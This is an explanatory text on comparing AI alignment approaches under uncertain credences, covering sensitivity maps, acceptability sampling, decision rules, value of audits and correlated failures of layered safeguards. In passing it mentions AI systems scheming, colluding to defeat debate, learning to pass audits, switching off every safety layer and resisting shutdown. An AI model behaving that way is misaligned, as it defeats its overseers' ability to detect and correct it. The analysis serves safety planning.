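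A careful analyst could catch this reversal by adding up the two losses, but that stops working when inputs are multiplied together. Suppose interpretability could prevent a fraction 0.4 of failures when internals are readable, instead of 0.3. Raising that fraction alone adds 0.045 to interpretability's score and raising *r* alone adds 0.075, but raising both adds 0.145, which is more than the sum of 0.12. Statisticians call this an interaction. *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), on the Autonomous University of Barcelona's research news site UABDivulga, gives the more dramatic example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs.

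The problem with varying one input at a time grows quickly with the number of inputs. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, picture the possible combinations of inputs as a cube with the best guesses at its centre. Moving one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so every tested point lies within a sphere that just touches the faces. The sphere fills about half of the cube with three inputs, but only 0.25% with ten.

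Many researchers make the mistake of testing sensitivity one input at a time. Saltelli and colleagues read 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that about a third did this. An earlier study put the figure at 96%, but it searched for keywords and so missed papers that used simple methods for varying several inputs at once.

### Maps for two inputs at a time

The simplest remedy is a two-way threshold map, like the earlier one of *s* and *r*. A table can include a third input if each cell gives the value of that input at which the top-ranked approach changes. The table below gives the value of *r* above which interpretability ranks first, for different values of *s* and of the fraction of failures that interpretability prevents when internals are readable.

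| *s* | Prevents 0.2 | Prevents 0.3 | Prevents 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | never first | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | never first | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Someone who is sure that *r* is at most 0.7 can rule out interpretability in every cell of the first column but in none of the last. In the middle column, whether they can rule it out depends on *s*.

Maps are easy to read, and people can find their own credences on them. But each map varies only two of the model's five inputs, so a reversal that needs small changes in four inputs might not appear on any of the ten possible maps. For example, starting from the best guesses, interpretability overtakes oversight if *r* and the fraction interpretability prevents both rise by 13%, while the fraction oversight prevents and the share of failures that doesn't come from scheming both fall by 13%. If only *r* changed, it would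 have to rise by 67%.

### Searching for the nearest reversal

With more inputs, a computer can search for the smallest change to the best guesses that puts another approach first. *Robust discrimination between uncertain management alternatives by iterative reflection on crossover point scenarios* (Guillaume, Arshad and colleagues, 2016) presents a method of this kind for environmental decisions, such as whether to store water underground. The computer finds the crossover points (the paper's term for break-even points) of greatest concern, and the analyst judges whether they are plausible. People often find it easier to judge a specific scenario than to give a range for every input in advance.

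The search needs a measure of distance, and the choice of measure can change the answer. In the three-approach model, control is the closest rival to oversight by straight-line distance on the map. Their nearest tie is 0.18 from the best guesses and requires raising only *s*. The nearest tie between oversight and interpretability is 0.21 away and requires raising *s* and *r* by 0.15 each.

But *s* has a narrower range than *r*, so a change of 0.15 in *s* is harder to believe. If the compiler instead measures each change as a fraction of the distance from the best guess to the limit, interpretability ties once both inputs have moved 75% of the way, to an *s* of about 0.36 and an *r* of about 0.64. Control ties only if *s* moves 119% of the way, beyond its limit. The second measure seems better when the compiler has good reasons for the ranges, and the first when the ranges are little more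 than guesses.

The same search works on complete priors, including how premises depend on one another. Another linear program finds the prior that makes the two approaches tie while moving the least probability between combinations of premises. For Ines, who gave X a credence of 0.8 and Z 0.4, approach A leads C by 0.4. If only X changes, it has to fall by 0.4 to produce a tie. But moving a probability of 0.2 from "X without Z" to "Z without X" also produces a tie, because it lowers X to 0.6 and raises Z to 0.6. This nearest reversal shows how little someone has to change their mind before A stops winning, while the least favourable prior from the earlier test of dominance shows how far behind A could fall within the set.

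Guillaume and colleagues intend the analyst to revise the model and its ranges after seeing each crossover point, then search again. This is a good way to learn about a problem, but it conflicts with the rule that the compiler should fix the set of priors before finding out which approach wins. Saltelli and colleagues warn that an honest analysis may give such a wide range of results that modellers are tempted to adjust the inputs. The compiler can learn from revisions and still guard against this temptation by reporting the result for the original set first, then the result for any revised set, with a reason for the revision that would make sense to someone who didn't know which approach it helped.

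### Sampling the whole set

The compiler can draw thousands of combinations of inputs at random and count how often each approach comes first, instead of looking for one reversal. In *SMAA*, Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) introduced this idea for groups whose members disagree about how much weight to give criteria such as cost and pollution. The method, now usually called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, finds which weights would make each option the best, so the members don't have to state their own.

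For alignment approaches, the computer can draw credences instead of weights. An approach's *rank acceptability* for first place is the share of draws in which it comes first. In *SMAA-2*, Lahdelma and Salminen (2001) extended the measure to lower ranks. The method also averages the inputs over the draws in which an option comes first, to describe that option's typical supporter.

If *s* and *r* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the shares are areas on the map, so the three-approach model doesn't even need a simulation:

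| Approach | First | Second | Third | Average *s* when first | Average *r* when first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50% | 19% | 31% | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Oversight | 34% | 26% | 41% | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Interpretability | 16% | 55% | 29% | 0.39 | 0.86 |

Interpretability ranks first least often, but it also ranks last least often. Lahdelma and Salminen considered all ranks because counting only first places can favour extreme options and hide a good compromise.

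Lahdelma and colleagues also propose a *confidence factor*, which tests whether the other data are accurate enough to support a decision. To compute it for interpretability, the compiler could hold *s* and *r* at the averages in the table and draw the fraction of failures that interpretability prevents from between 0.2 and 0.4, instead of fixing it at 0.3. Interpretability would still come first in about 94% of draws, so someone with those credences doesn't need a much better estimate of that fraction before choosing.

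### Results that depend on the edges

Suppose the compiler limits *s* to between 0.1 and 0.4 and *r* to between 0.2 and 0.6. Oversight then ties with interpretability for first place when *s* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.6, and is strictly ahead everywhere else, so it dominates both of the other approaches.

Raising the upper limit on *r* to 0.7 puts interpretability first in about 3% of the box. If the compiler instead keeps *r* at 0.6 or below and raises the limit on *s* to 0.5, control comes first in about 18% of it. Oversight's dominance therefore depends on two limits that the compiler could easily have set slightly higher. Readers can't tell this from the word "dominates" alone, so it is worth moving each limit outwards and reporting where oversight stops dominating.

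A share of 97% isn't dominance either, because the compiler has already accepted the credences in the remaining 3% as reasonable. Someone who holds them has a good reason to choose interpretability.

The shares also depend on how the computer draws the inputs. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) makes this explicit by calculating the indices from a probability distribution over the possible weights. For credences, that distribution is itself a prior. Suppose the computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1 and uses the lower one as *s*, but draws *r* as before. Every combination of *s* and *r* is still possible, but low values of *s* are now more likely:

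| How the computer draws *s* | Control first | Oversight first | Interpretability first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random number | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| The lower of two random numbers | 26% | 54% | 20% |

Picking the approach with the largest share therefore brings back the single prior that the method was meant to avoid. Even the seemingly neutral choice of drawing every value with equal probability sets the average *s* at 0.5, which Wentworth would surely dispute.

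Random draws can also miss a small region entirely. If a reversal requires ten independent inputs to be in the top fifth of their ranges at once, only about one draw in ten million will produce it. To establish dominance, the compiler should check every combination of the ranges' endpoints, as before. With ranges for all five inputs, that takes 32 calculations for each pair.

Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, propose two ways to measure how much of a set of priors supports an option without choosing a sampling distribution. The *maximal extent* is the greatest distance between two priors under which the option is best. In the earlier coin example, it is 27 percentage points for option 3. This measure can exaggerate the support for an option that is best only in a long, thin region, so the *uniform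 extent* measures how large a shape fits inside the region. Both measures still depend on the limits of the set and on how the compiler measures distance, but they don't require a claim about which priors are more likely.

### When the model itself is wrong

All of these methods change the numbers in a model but keep its structure, meaning its inputs and how they combine. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by the health economist Bates, illustrates the difference between a model's numbers and its structure. Bates surveyed 42 people about six steps that would lead from the invention of advanced AI to a catastrophe caused by an AI out of human control. Each of 5,000 simulations picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers together.

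Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%, but Bates's headline estimate from the simulations is 1.6%. About half of the simulated risks are below 3%, while about 5% are at least 50%. A single low answer makes the product small, and a high answer elsewhere can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 100%.

The gap between the two figures comes largely from how Bates summarised the simulations. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low risks much more influence than an ordinary average does. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader calculated an ordinary average of 9.65%, although even this is puzzling because independent draws should average close to 18.7%. The reader also described a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, with a chance of winning that is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet gains $5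 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of only about 9%, so anyone using it would turn the bet down. The ordinary average is the right summary for comparing approaches by expected value.

Bates replied that the full distribution matters more than any average. The distribution does help show whether a 10% risk reflects broad agreement or a mixture of very safe and very dangerous possibilities, but it also depends on the model. Bates acknowledges that the results hold only "under quite specific structural assumptions". The model assumes that catastrophe requires all six steps and considers only one AI, and the method breaks down if the answers are correlated. When Bates merged some steps, reducing the total to four, very low risks became somewhat less common.

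Dropping the assumption of a single AI could make a much larger difference. Suppose each advanced AI system independently has a 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, and containing one does not help contain the others. With ten systems, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 15%. Running more simulations of Bates's original model would not reveal this, because that model assumes a single AI.

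The three-approach model has the same weakness, because it assumes that a failure prevented by control stays prevented. Allowing for later failures in half of those cases, as before, lowers control's coefficient to 0.2. With *s* and *r* still equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, control's share of first places falls from 50% to 21%, while oversight's rises to 42% and interpretability's to 37%.

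The compiler can build two or three models that sensible people might defend and run the whole comparison in each. If one approach dominates in all of them, the result is much stronger. If the winner changes, the compiler should show the results separately, since averaging them requires a probability for each model. This method covers only model structures that somebody has thought of, so it helps to ask a critic of the leading approach to design one of the models.

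### Reporting the result

A report needs to include the set of priors, the nearest reversal and the premises that drive it. For the example at the start of this section, it might read:

Oversight ranks first at our best guesses (*s* = 0.25, *r* = 0.45). When *s* varies between 0.1 and 0.4 and *r* between 0.2 and 0.7, oversight dominates control, but neither it nor interpretability dominates the other. The closest point to our best guesses at which interpretability overtakes oversight is *s* = 0.36 and *r* = 0.64, with each change measured relative to its range. The change in *r* accounts for 63% of oversight's lost lead, and the change in *s* accounts for the rest. We held fixed the fraction of failures that each approach prevents, and assumed that prevented failures don't recur.

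The 63% comes from multiplying each input's change by its effect on the lead. In a model with interactions, the split would depend on the order of the changes, so it is safer to list which inputs moved and how far. If the report includes rank acceptability, it should describe, next to the shares, how the computer drew the inputs. It should also name any premise that doesn't matter for a particular pair, such as *r* for control and oversight.

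## Choosing when no approach dominates

Companies and funders often have to choose between approaches that nobody can rank, and their choice can depend heavily on the decision rule they use. For example, in the invented three-approach model, control removes 0.4*s* of the total probability of failure, oversight removes 0.3(1 − *s*) and interpretability removes 0.3*r*, where *s* is scheming's share of failures and *r* is the credence that people can read a model's internals. Suppose *s* ranges from 0.25 to 0.6 and *r* from 0.35 to 0.9. Each approach comes first under some of these priors, so none dominates another.

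| Approach | Worst case | Largest regret | Best guess (*s* = 0.5, *r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Oversight | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Interpretability | 0.105 | 0.135 | 0.15 |

An approach's regret under a prior is how much worse it does than the best approach under that prior. Someone who wants the best worst case chooses oversight, someone who wants to minimise their largest regret chooses interpretability, and someone who relies on the best guess chooses control.

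### What speaks for each rule

The most cautious policy is to discard only the dominated approaches. This adds no assumptions that people might dispute, and it lets people weigh considerations outside the model, such as which approach the staff already know how to use or which decision would be easiest to undo. But it doesn't narrow the choice in this example, because none of the approaches is dominated.

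Choosing the approach with the best worst case suits a developer who has promised to keep risk below a fixed limit, because they need an approach that meets the limit under every reasonable prior. The drawback is that the choice depends on the most extreme priors in the set. For example, raising the upper bound on *s* from 0.60 to 0.66 lowers oversight's worst case to 0.102 and switches the choice to interpretability.

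Minimising regret also counts missed opportunities. Oversight has the best worst case, but under some priors it removes 0.15 less than interpretability would. However, adding an approach that the rule rejects can change which of the others it selects. For example, if approach D removes 0.45(1 − *r*), its largest regret is 0.225, the worst of the four. But D does very well when internals are hard to read, which raises interpretability's largest regret to 0.1875 and oversight's to only 0.1725. The rule now selects oversight, even though oversight and interpretability each remove as much as before.

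Adopting a single prior avoids both problems, and someone deciding alone has little reason to ignore their own credences. If their prior is in the set, they can discard dominated approaches first and then use that prior to choose from the rest, and the two steps won't conflict. But they can't expect people with other priors to accept the second step.

### Dividing effort between approaches

Splitting effort between approaches can be better than choosing an approach that no single rival dominates. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, one option is worth 1 if a claim is true and 0 otherwise, another is worth 1 if the claim is false and 0 otherwise, and a third is always worth 0.4. If credences in the claim range from 0.25 to 0.75, neither of the first two options dominates the third, because each has an expected value of only 0.25 at one end of the range. But splitting effort equally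 between those two has an expected value of 0.5 at every credence, which is always more than the third option's 0.4.

Schervish and colleagues prove a general version of this result for sets of priors that are convex and include their boundary. If an option isn't best under any prior in the set, then some mixture of options that are each best under at least one prior has a higher expected value than that option under every prior in the set.

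The same thing happens in the three-approach model if *r* can't be above 0.55. Interpretability then removes at most 0.165. No single rival dominates it, because control removes only 0.10 when *s* is 0.25 and oversight removes only 0.12 when *s* is 0.6. But suppose a funder puts 3/7 of its money into control and 4/7 into oversight:

(3/7) × 0.4s + (4/7) × 0.3(1 − s) ≈ 0.171

The terms in *s* cancel, so this division removes 0.171 whatever share of failures scheming accounts for. A funder choosing between the division and interpretability doesn't have to settle the argument about scheming.

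This calculation assumes that half the money buys half the effect. That might be nearly true for a funder supporting many small projects, but not for an approach that needs an expensive team or computing cluster before it produces anything. If splitting the money wasted more than about 4% of its effect, interpretability would come out ahead under some priors. A company with only one model to train also can't divide it 3/7 and 4/7 between two methods.

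Diminishing returns make splitting effort more attractive. If each unit of oversight prevents 30% of the remaining failures that don't involve scheming, half a unit prevents about 16% of them, slightly more than half of 30%. With diminishing returns, interpretability could still be worth some funding, because its first dollar may do more good than the last dollar spent on control or oversight.

### Whether anything beyond dominance is justified

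DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that people often have no justification for going beyond dominance. The argument is about impartial altruism, which means caring about the consequences for everyone, everywhere and at all times. To prefer A to B on those grounds, someone needs a reason to think an ideal reasoner who could add up all the consequences would give A the higher expected value. But people haven't thought of many of the consequences, and they can describe others only vaguely. There are many equally defensible ways to fill in the details, some favouring A and others B. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruism gives no reason to prefer any action to any other.

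On this view, choosing the option with the best worst case or relying on a best guess only hides an arbitrary step. DiGiovanni instead prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every prior. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains that someone may then choose any option unless they prefer another to it. They could fund control, interpretability or neither.

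One objection is that people have to choose something. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose isn't a reason to favour A over B. A second objection is that unknown good and bad consequences should cancel out. But not knowing which outweighs the other is different from knowing that they balance exactly, and discovering one new consequence would upset the balance. A third objection is that human intuitions are probably at least slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni accepts that this is some evidence, but says that nobody has directly tested intuitions about total consequences, and that it is unclear how to weigh this evidence against biases in which possibilities people think of.

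A more technical objection is that people who leave options unranked can end up worse off through a series of permitted choices. Suppose a funder swaps A for C, then swaps C for a version of A that is worth 0.01 less. If C is incomparable with both versions of A, neither swap breaks the dominance rule, but the funder has lost 0.01. DiGiovanni answers that this objection relies on *decision-tree separability*, roughly the principle that people should judge their remaining options without considering those they have already turned down. A funder that rejects this principle can keep a record of the options it has turned down and refuse anything worse than one of them.

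DiGiovanni's argument applies less clearly to narrow questions, such as which monitor would catch more sabotage at a company next year. DiGiovanni accepts that problems much simpler than improving the whole future can have answers, because those answers don't depend on arbitrary choices about the details. The argument also doesn't undermine other values, such as honesty and compassion. It is therefore a much bigger problem for a philanthropist who wants to do the most good over the whole future than for an engineer with a well-defined success event.

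JohannWolfgang (2026), in *A Note Against the Maximality Rule*, objects that the dominance rule uses only the extremes of a set of priors. If someone puts the probability that pausing AI development would reduce extinction risk between 0.45 and 0.65, most of that range favours a pause. But the rule still permits supporting a pause, opposing it or doing nothing, just as it would if the odds were exactly even.

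Thornley's (2026) winning essay, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, uses the dominance rule to argue against DiGiovanni's conclusion. If an action isn't best under any prior, some mixture of actions is better under every prior, so people are justified in preferring the mixture. Thornley proposes ruling out such actions and choosing one that is uniquely best under at least one prior. In the alignment example where *r* was at most 0.55, this would rule out interpretability but still permit either control or oversight.

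In *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), one judge commented that being uniquely best under a single prior is very thin support for an action, because the same action might be terrible under another. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company could be the best choice under one prior, while another recommends leaving to campaign for a pause. In the comments on the essay, Thornley conceded that a proposed test for ruling out actions didn't work, because an action may not be uniquely best under any prior even though no mixture of other actions beats it. If the constant option in Schervish and colleagues' example were worth 0.5 instead of 0.4, it would at most tie for best, but an equal mixture of the other two options would be no better.

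Magnus Vinding argues that preferences should come in degrees, so that a single prior that favors the other option doesn't erase a clear preference. One of Vinding's formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' expected-value ranges by half the ranges' combined width. A score above 1 means that the ranges don't overlap, which is interval dominance. Because the formula uses only the ranges, it can miss that one option is better under every prior, as interval dominance can. In an earlier example, A's expected value ran from 0.40 to 0.80 and B's from 0.28 to 0.72, and A was better under every prior, but the formula gives A a score of only 0.24.

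One judge suggested comparing A's largest lead over B with B's largest lead over A. This gives the right ranking in that example, but its rankings can form a cycle. Suppose A is worth 5, 5 and 0 under three priors, B is worth 2, 7 and 2, and C is always worth 4. A's largest lead over B is 3 and B's over A is 2, so A ranks above B. By the same test, B ranks above C and C above A.

According to Aldred and Tremlett, the competition didn't significantly change the judges' minds, although DiGiovanni was one of the three judges. The dispute is still open. A practical response is to report dominance results separately from any further choice and to name the rule behind that choice, so that a reader who rejects the rule can still use the dominance results.

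### When evidence is worth buying

DiGiovanni mentions that people who accept much of the argument could save resources until the situation is clearer. Waiting helps only if the choice could change. In an earlier invented example, a company chose between monitoring that guards against scheming and better human review of an AI's work. Monitoring was better by 3 if the AI was scheming and worse by 2 if it wasn't, so the break-even credence in scheming was 40%.

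Suppose the company's credence in scheming is 30%, so it plans to use human review. It could first buy an audit that flags 60% of scheming AIs and 20% of the others. A flag would raise its credence to 56% and make it switch to monitoring. Counting the cases where switching helps and the cases where it hurts, the audit is worth

0.3 × 0.6 × 3 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.26

A less accurate audit might flag 60% of scheming AIs and 45% of the others. A flag would raise the company's credence to only 36%. The company would choose human review whatever the audit found, so the audit would be worth nothing for this decision.

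Comparing odds is a quick way to check. The company puts the odds of scheming at 3 to 7, and the break-even odds are 2 to 3. A flag raises those odds to break-even only if a scheming AI is at least 1.56 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one. That ratio is 3 for the better audit, which is enough, but only 1.33 for the less accurate one.

The better audit's value depends on the company's starting credence:

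| Credence in scheming | Choice without the audit | Value of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Human review | 0 |
| 20% | Human review | 0.04 |
| 30% | Human review | 0.26 |
| 40% | Tie | 0.48 |
| 55% | Monitoring | 0.06 |
| 70% | Monitoring | 0 |

The audit is worth most to people near the break-even point and nothing to those far from it. It can also settle a disagreement. If credences run from 20% to 55%, neither monitoring nor human review dominates. A flag raises everyone's credence to at least 43%, so everyone prefers monitoring. If the result is clean, nobody's credence is above 38%, and everyone prefers human review.

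If the audit costs less than 0.04, including any harm caused by the delay, buying it is better than making either choice immediately under every prior in that range. The funders can therefore agree on the audit while disagreeing about scheming, as long as they agree on how reliable the audit is. Someone who thinks scheming AIs would learn to pass might expect it to flag only 25% of them, and at a 30% credence in scheming, that person should pay nothing for it.

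### Why a ranking doesn't settle a portfolio

Developers who combine safeguards may do better to pair an approach with one that shares few of its failure modes than with the next one in the ranking. In Dung and Mai's table, debate and representation engineering are incomparable, and the only failure mode they definitely share is dangerous generalisation from alignment training. RLHF ranks above RLAIF, but the two share five failure modes.

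To see what this does to a combination, suppose that each failure mode has an independent probability of 0.1 and that a technique fails exactly when one of its failure modes occurs. Suppose also that debate is affordable, and that one working technique is enough to prevent harm. (These assumptions are for illustration.)

| Techniques used | Failure modes shared | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
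| RLHF | – | 59% |
| Debate | – | 59% |
| Representation engineering | – | 81% |
| RLHF and RLAIF | 5 | 59% |
| Representation engineering and RLHF | 2 | 81% |
| Representation engineering and debate | 1 | 87% |

RLHF and debate do equally well alone, but only debate adds protection when combined with representation engineering. RLHF shares both of representation engineering's failure modes, so it never works when representation engineering fails. This is why Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often prioritise techniques that fail in different conditions from the others, even if they fail more often.

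Counting shared failure modes misses cases where two techniques fail for different reasons. Early deception defeats representation engineering and collusion defeats debate, so both techniques fail if the two problems occur together. Such coincidences account for about 3 percentage points of this pair's 13% chance of failure. The result also depends on whether dangerous generalisation defeats representation engineering, on which Dung and Mai are inconsistent. Their table and detailed analysis include it as a failure mode, but their discussion lists only early deception. If the discussion is right, the pair's chance of failure drops from 13% to 4%.

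Correlation matters even more with many layers. Dung and Mai's ten layers, each failing 10% of the time, all fail together one time in ten billion if they are independent and one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance of something that defeats every layer, such as an AI that can switch them all off, and that the layers otherwise fail independently. If each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, the chance of total failure is about 1.8% with two layers, 1.07% with three and 1.00% with ten. After the third layer, removing the common weakness would reduce the risk far more than adding another safeguard.

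### When a second supporting argument lowers confidence

Arguments for safety are harder to combine than safeguards. A backup that doesn't interfere with the main safeguard can't make the system less safe, but a favorable result from a second line of evidence can make a reasonable person less confident that the system is safe.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models someone using two arguments to judge whether a safety system fails less than once per thousand times it is needed. The first argument is that the system has run many times without an observed failure, which relies on an *oracle*, the means of deciding whether each test result was correct. The second is that formal verification shows the system meets its specification, but the specification could be wrong.

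Two arguments often work better than one. With one set of assumptions, each argument alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and together they leave 4.5%. But Littlewood and Wright also found a case where adding the second argument backfires:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

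Passing verification can be evidence that the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright assume that any system passes when the specification is wrong. In this case, very few systems would pass against a correct specification, so a pass is roughly 100 times as likely if the specification is wrong. The person also believes that a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle. After the tests alone, they put the probability that both are wrong at 0.04%. The successful verification raises it to 3.7%, which makes the thousands of successful tests less convincing.

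Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the numbers needed for this result look unrealistic, including the initial near certainty that the specification is correct, and they don't claim that real experts would hold such beliefs. They also found no case where adding successful tests to a successful verification lowered confidence. The example is still a good reason to be careful when two safety arguments share an assumption. If a debate judge and a tool for reading a model's internals both learned from the same faulty examples of honest behaviour, their agreement might mean only that they had learned the same mistake.

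### Whether the layers fit together

Debate and representation engineering are a good pair only if a developer can use both on the same model. That is uncertain because debate is meant to happen while a model gains its abilities, and representation engineering comes afterwards. Dung and Mai therefore recommend much more research on adding debate to the usual training process, and suggest that leading AI companies are well placed to do it. If adding debate works, developers could apply representation engineering as an extra layer.

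In the calculation above, debate adds to representation engineering only in cases of early deception. If the debate training came too late to prevent or expose that deception, the pair would be no better than representation engineering alone. Dung and Mai say it is still unknown whether a small amount of debate training would be enough.

In theory, Scientist AI complements representation engineering even better, because the two share no failure modes in the table. It could also serve as a guardrail for a separate AI that does pursue goals, so a developer might not have to build its main system in a new way. But Dung and Mai think that combining Scientist AI with current training methods needs substantial research, and developers may never use it because of its high safety tax.

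An alignment approach can be useful in reserve even if it's incompatible with the one in use. Dung and Mai give the example of AIs that start to resist being shut down. A developer would then benefit from having another training method ready that makes such resistance less likely. But someone has to fund that method's development before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

When two layers can run together, developers can test how often they fail together by trying the same attacks on both. Suppose each layer misses 20 of 200 attacks. If the misses were independent, about 2 attacks would get past both layers. If 12 do, the second layer stops only 8 of the 20 attacks that the first one missed, even though it stops 90% of attacks overall.
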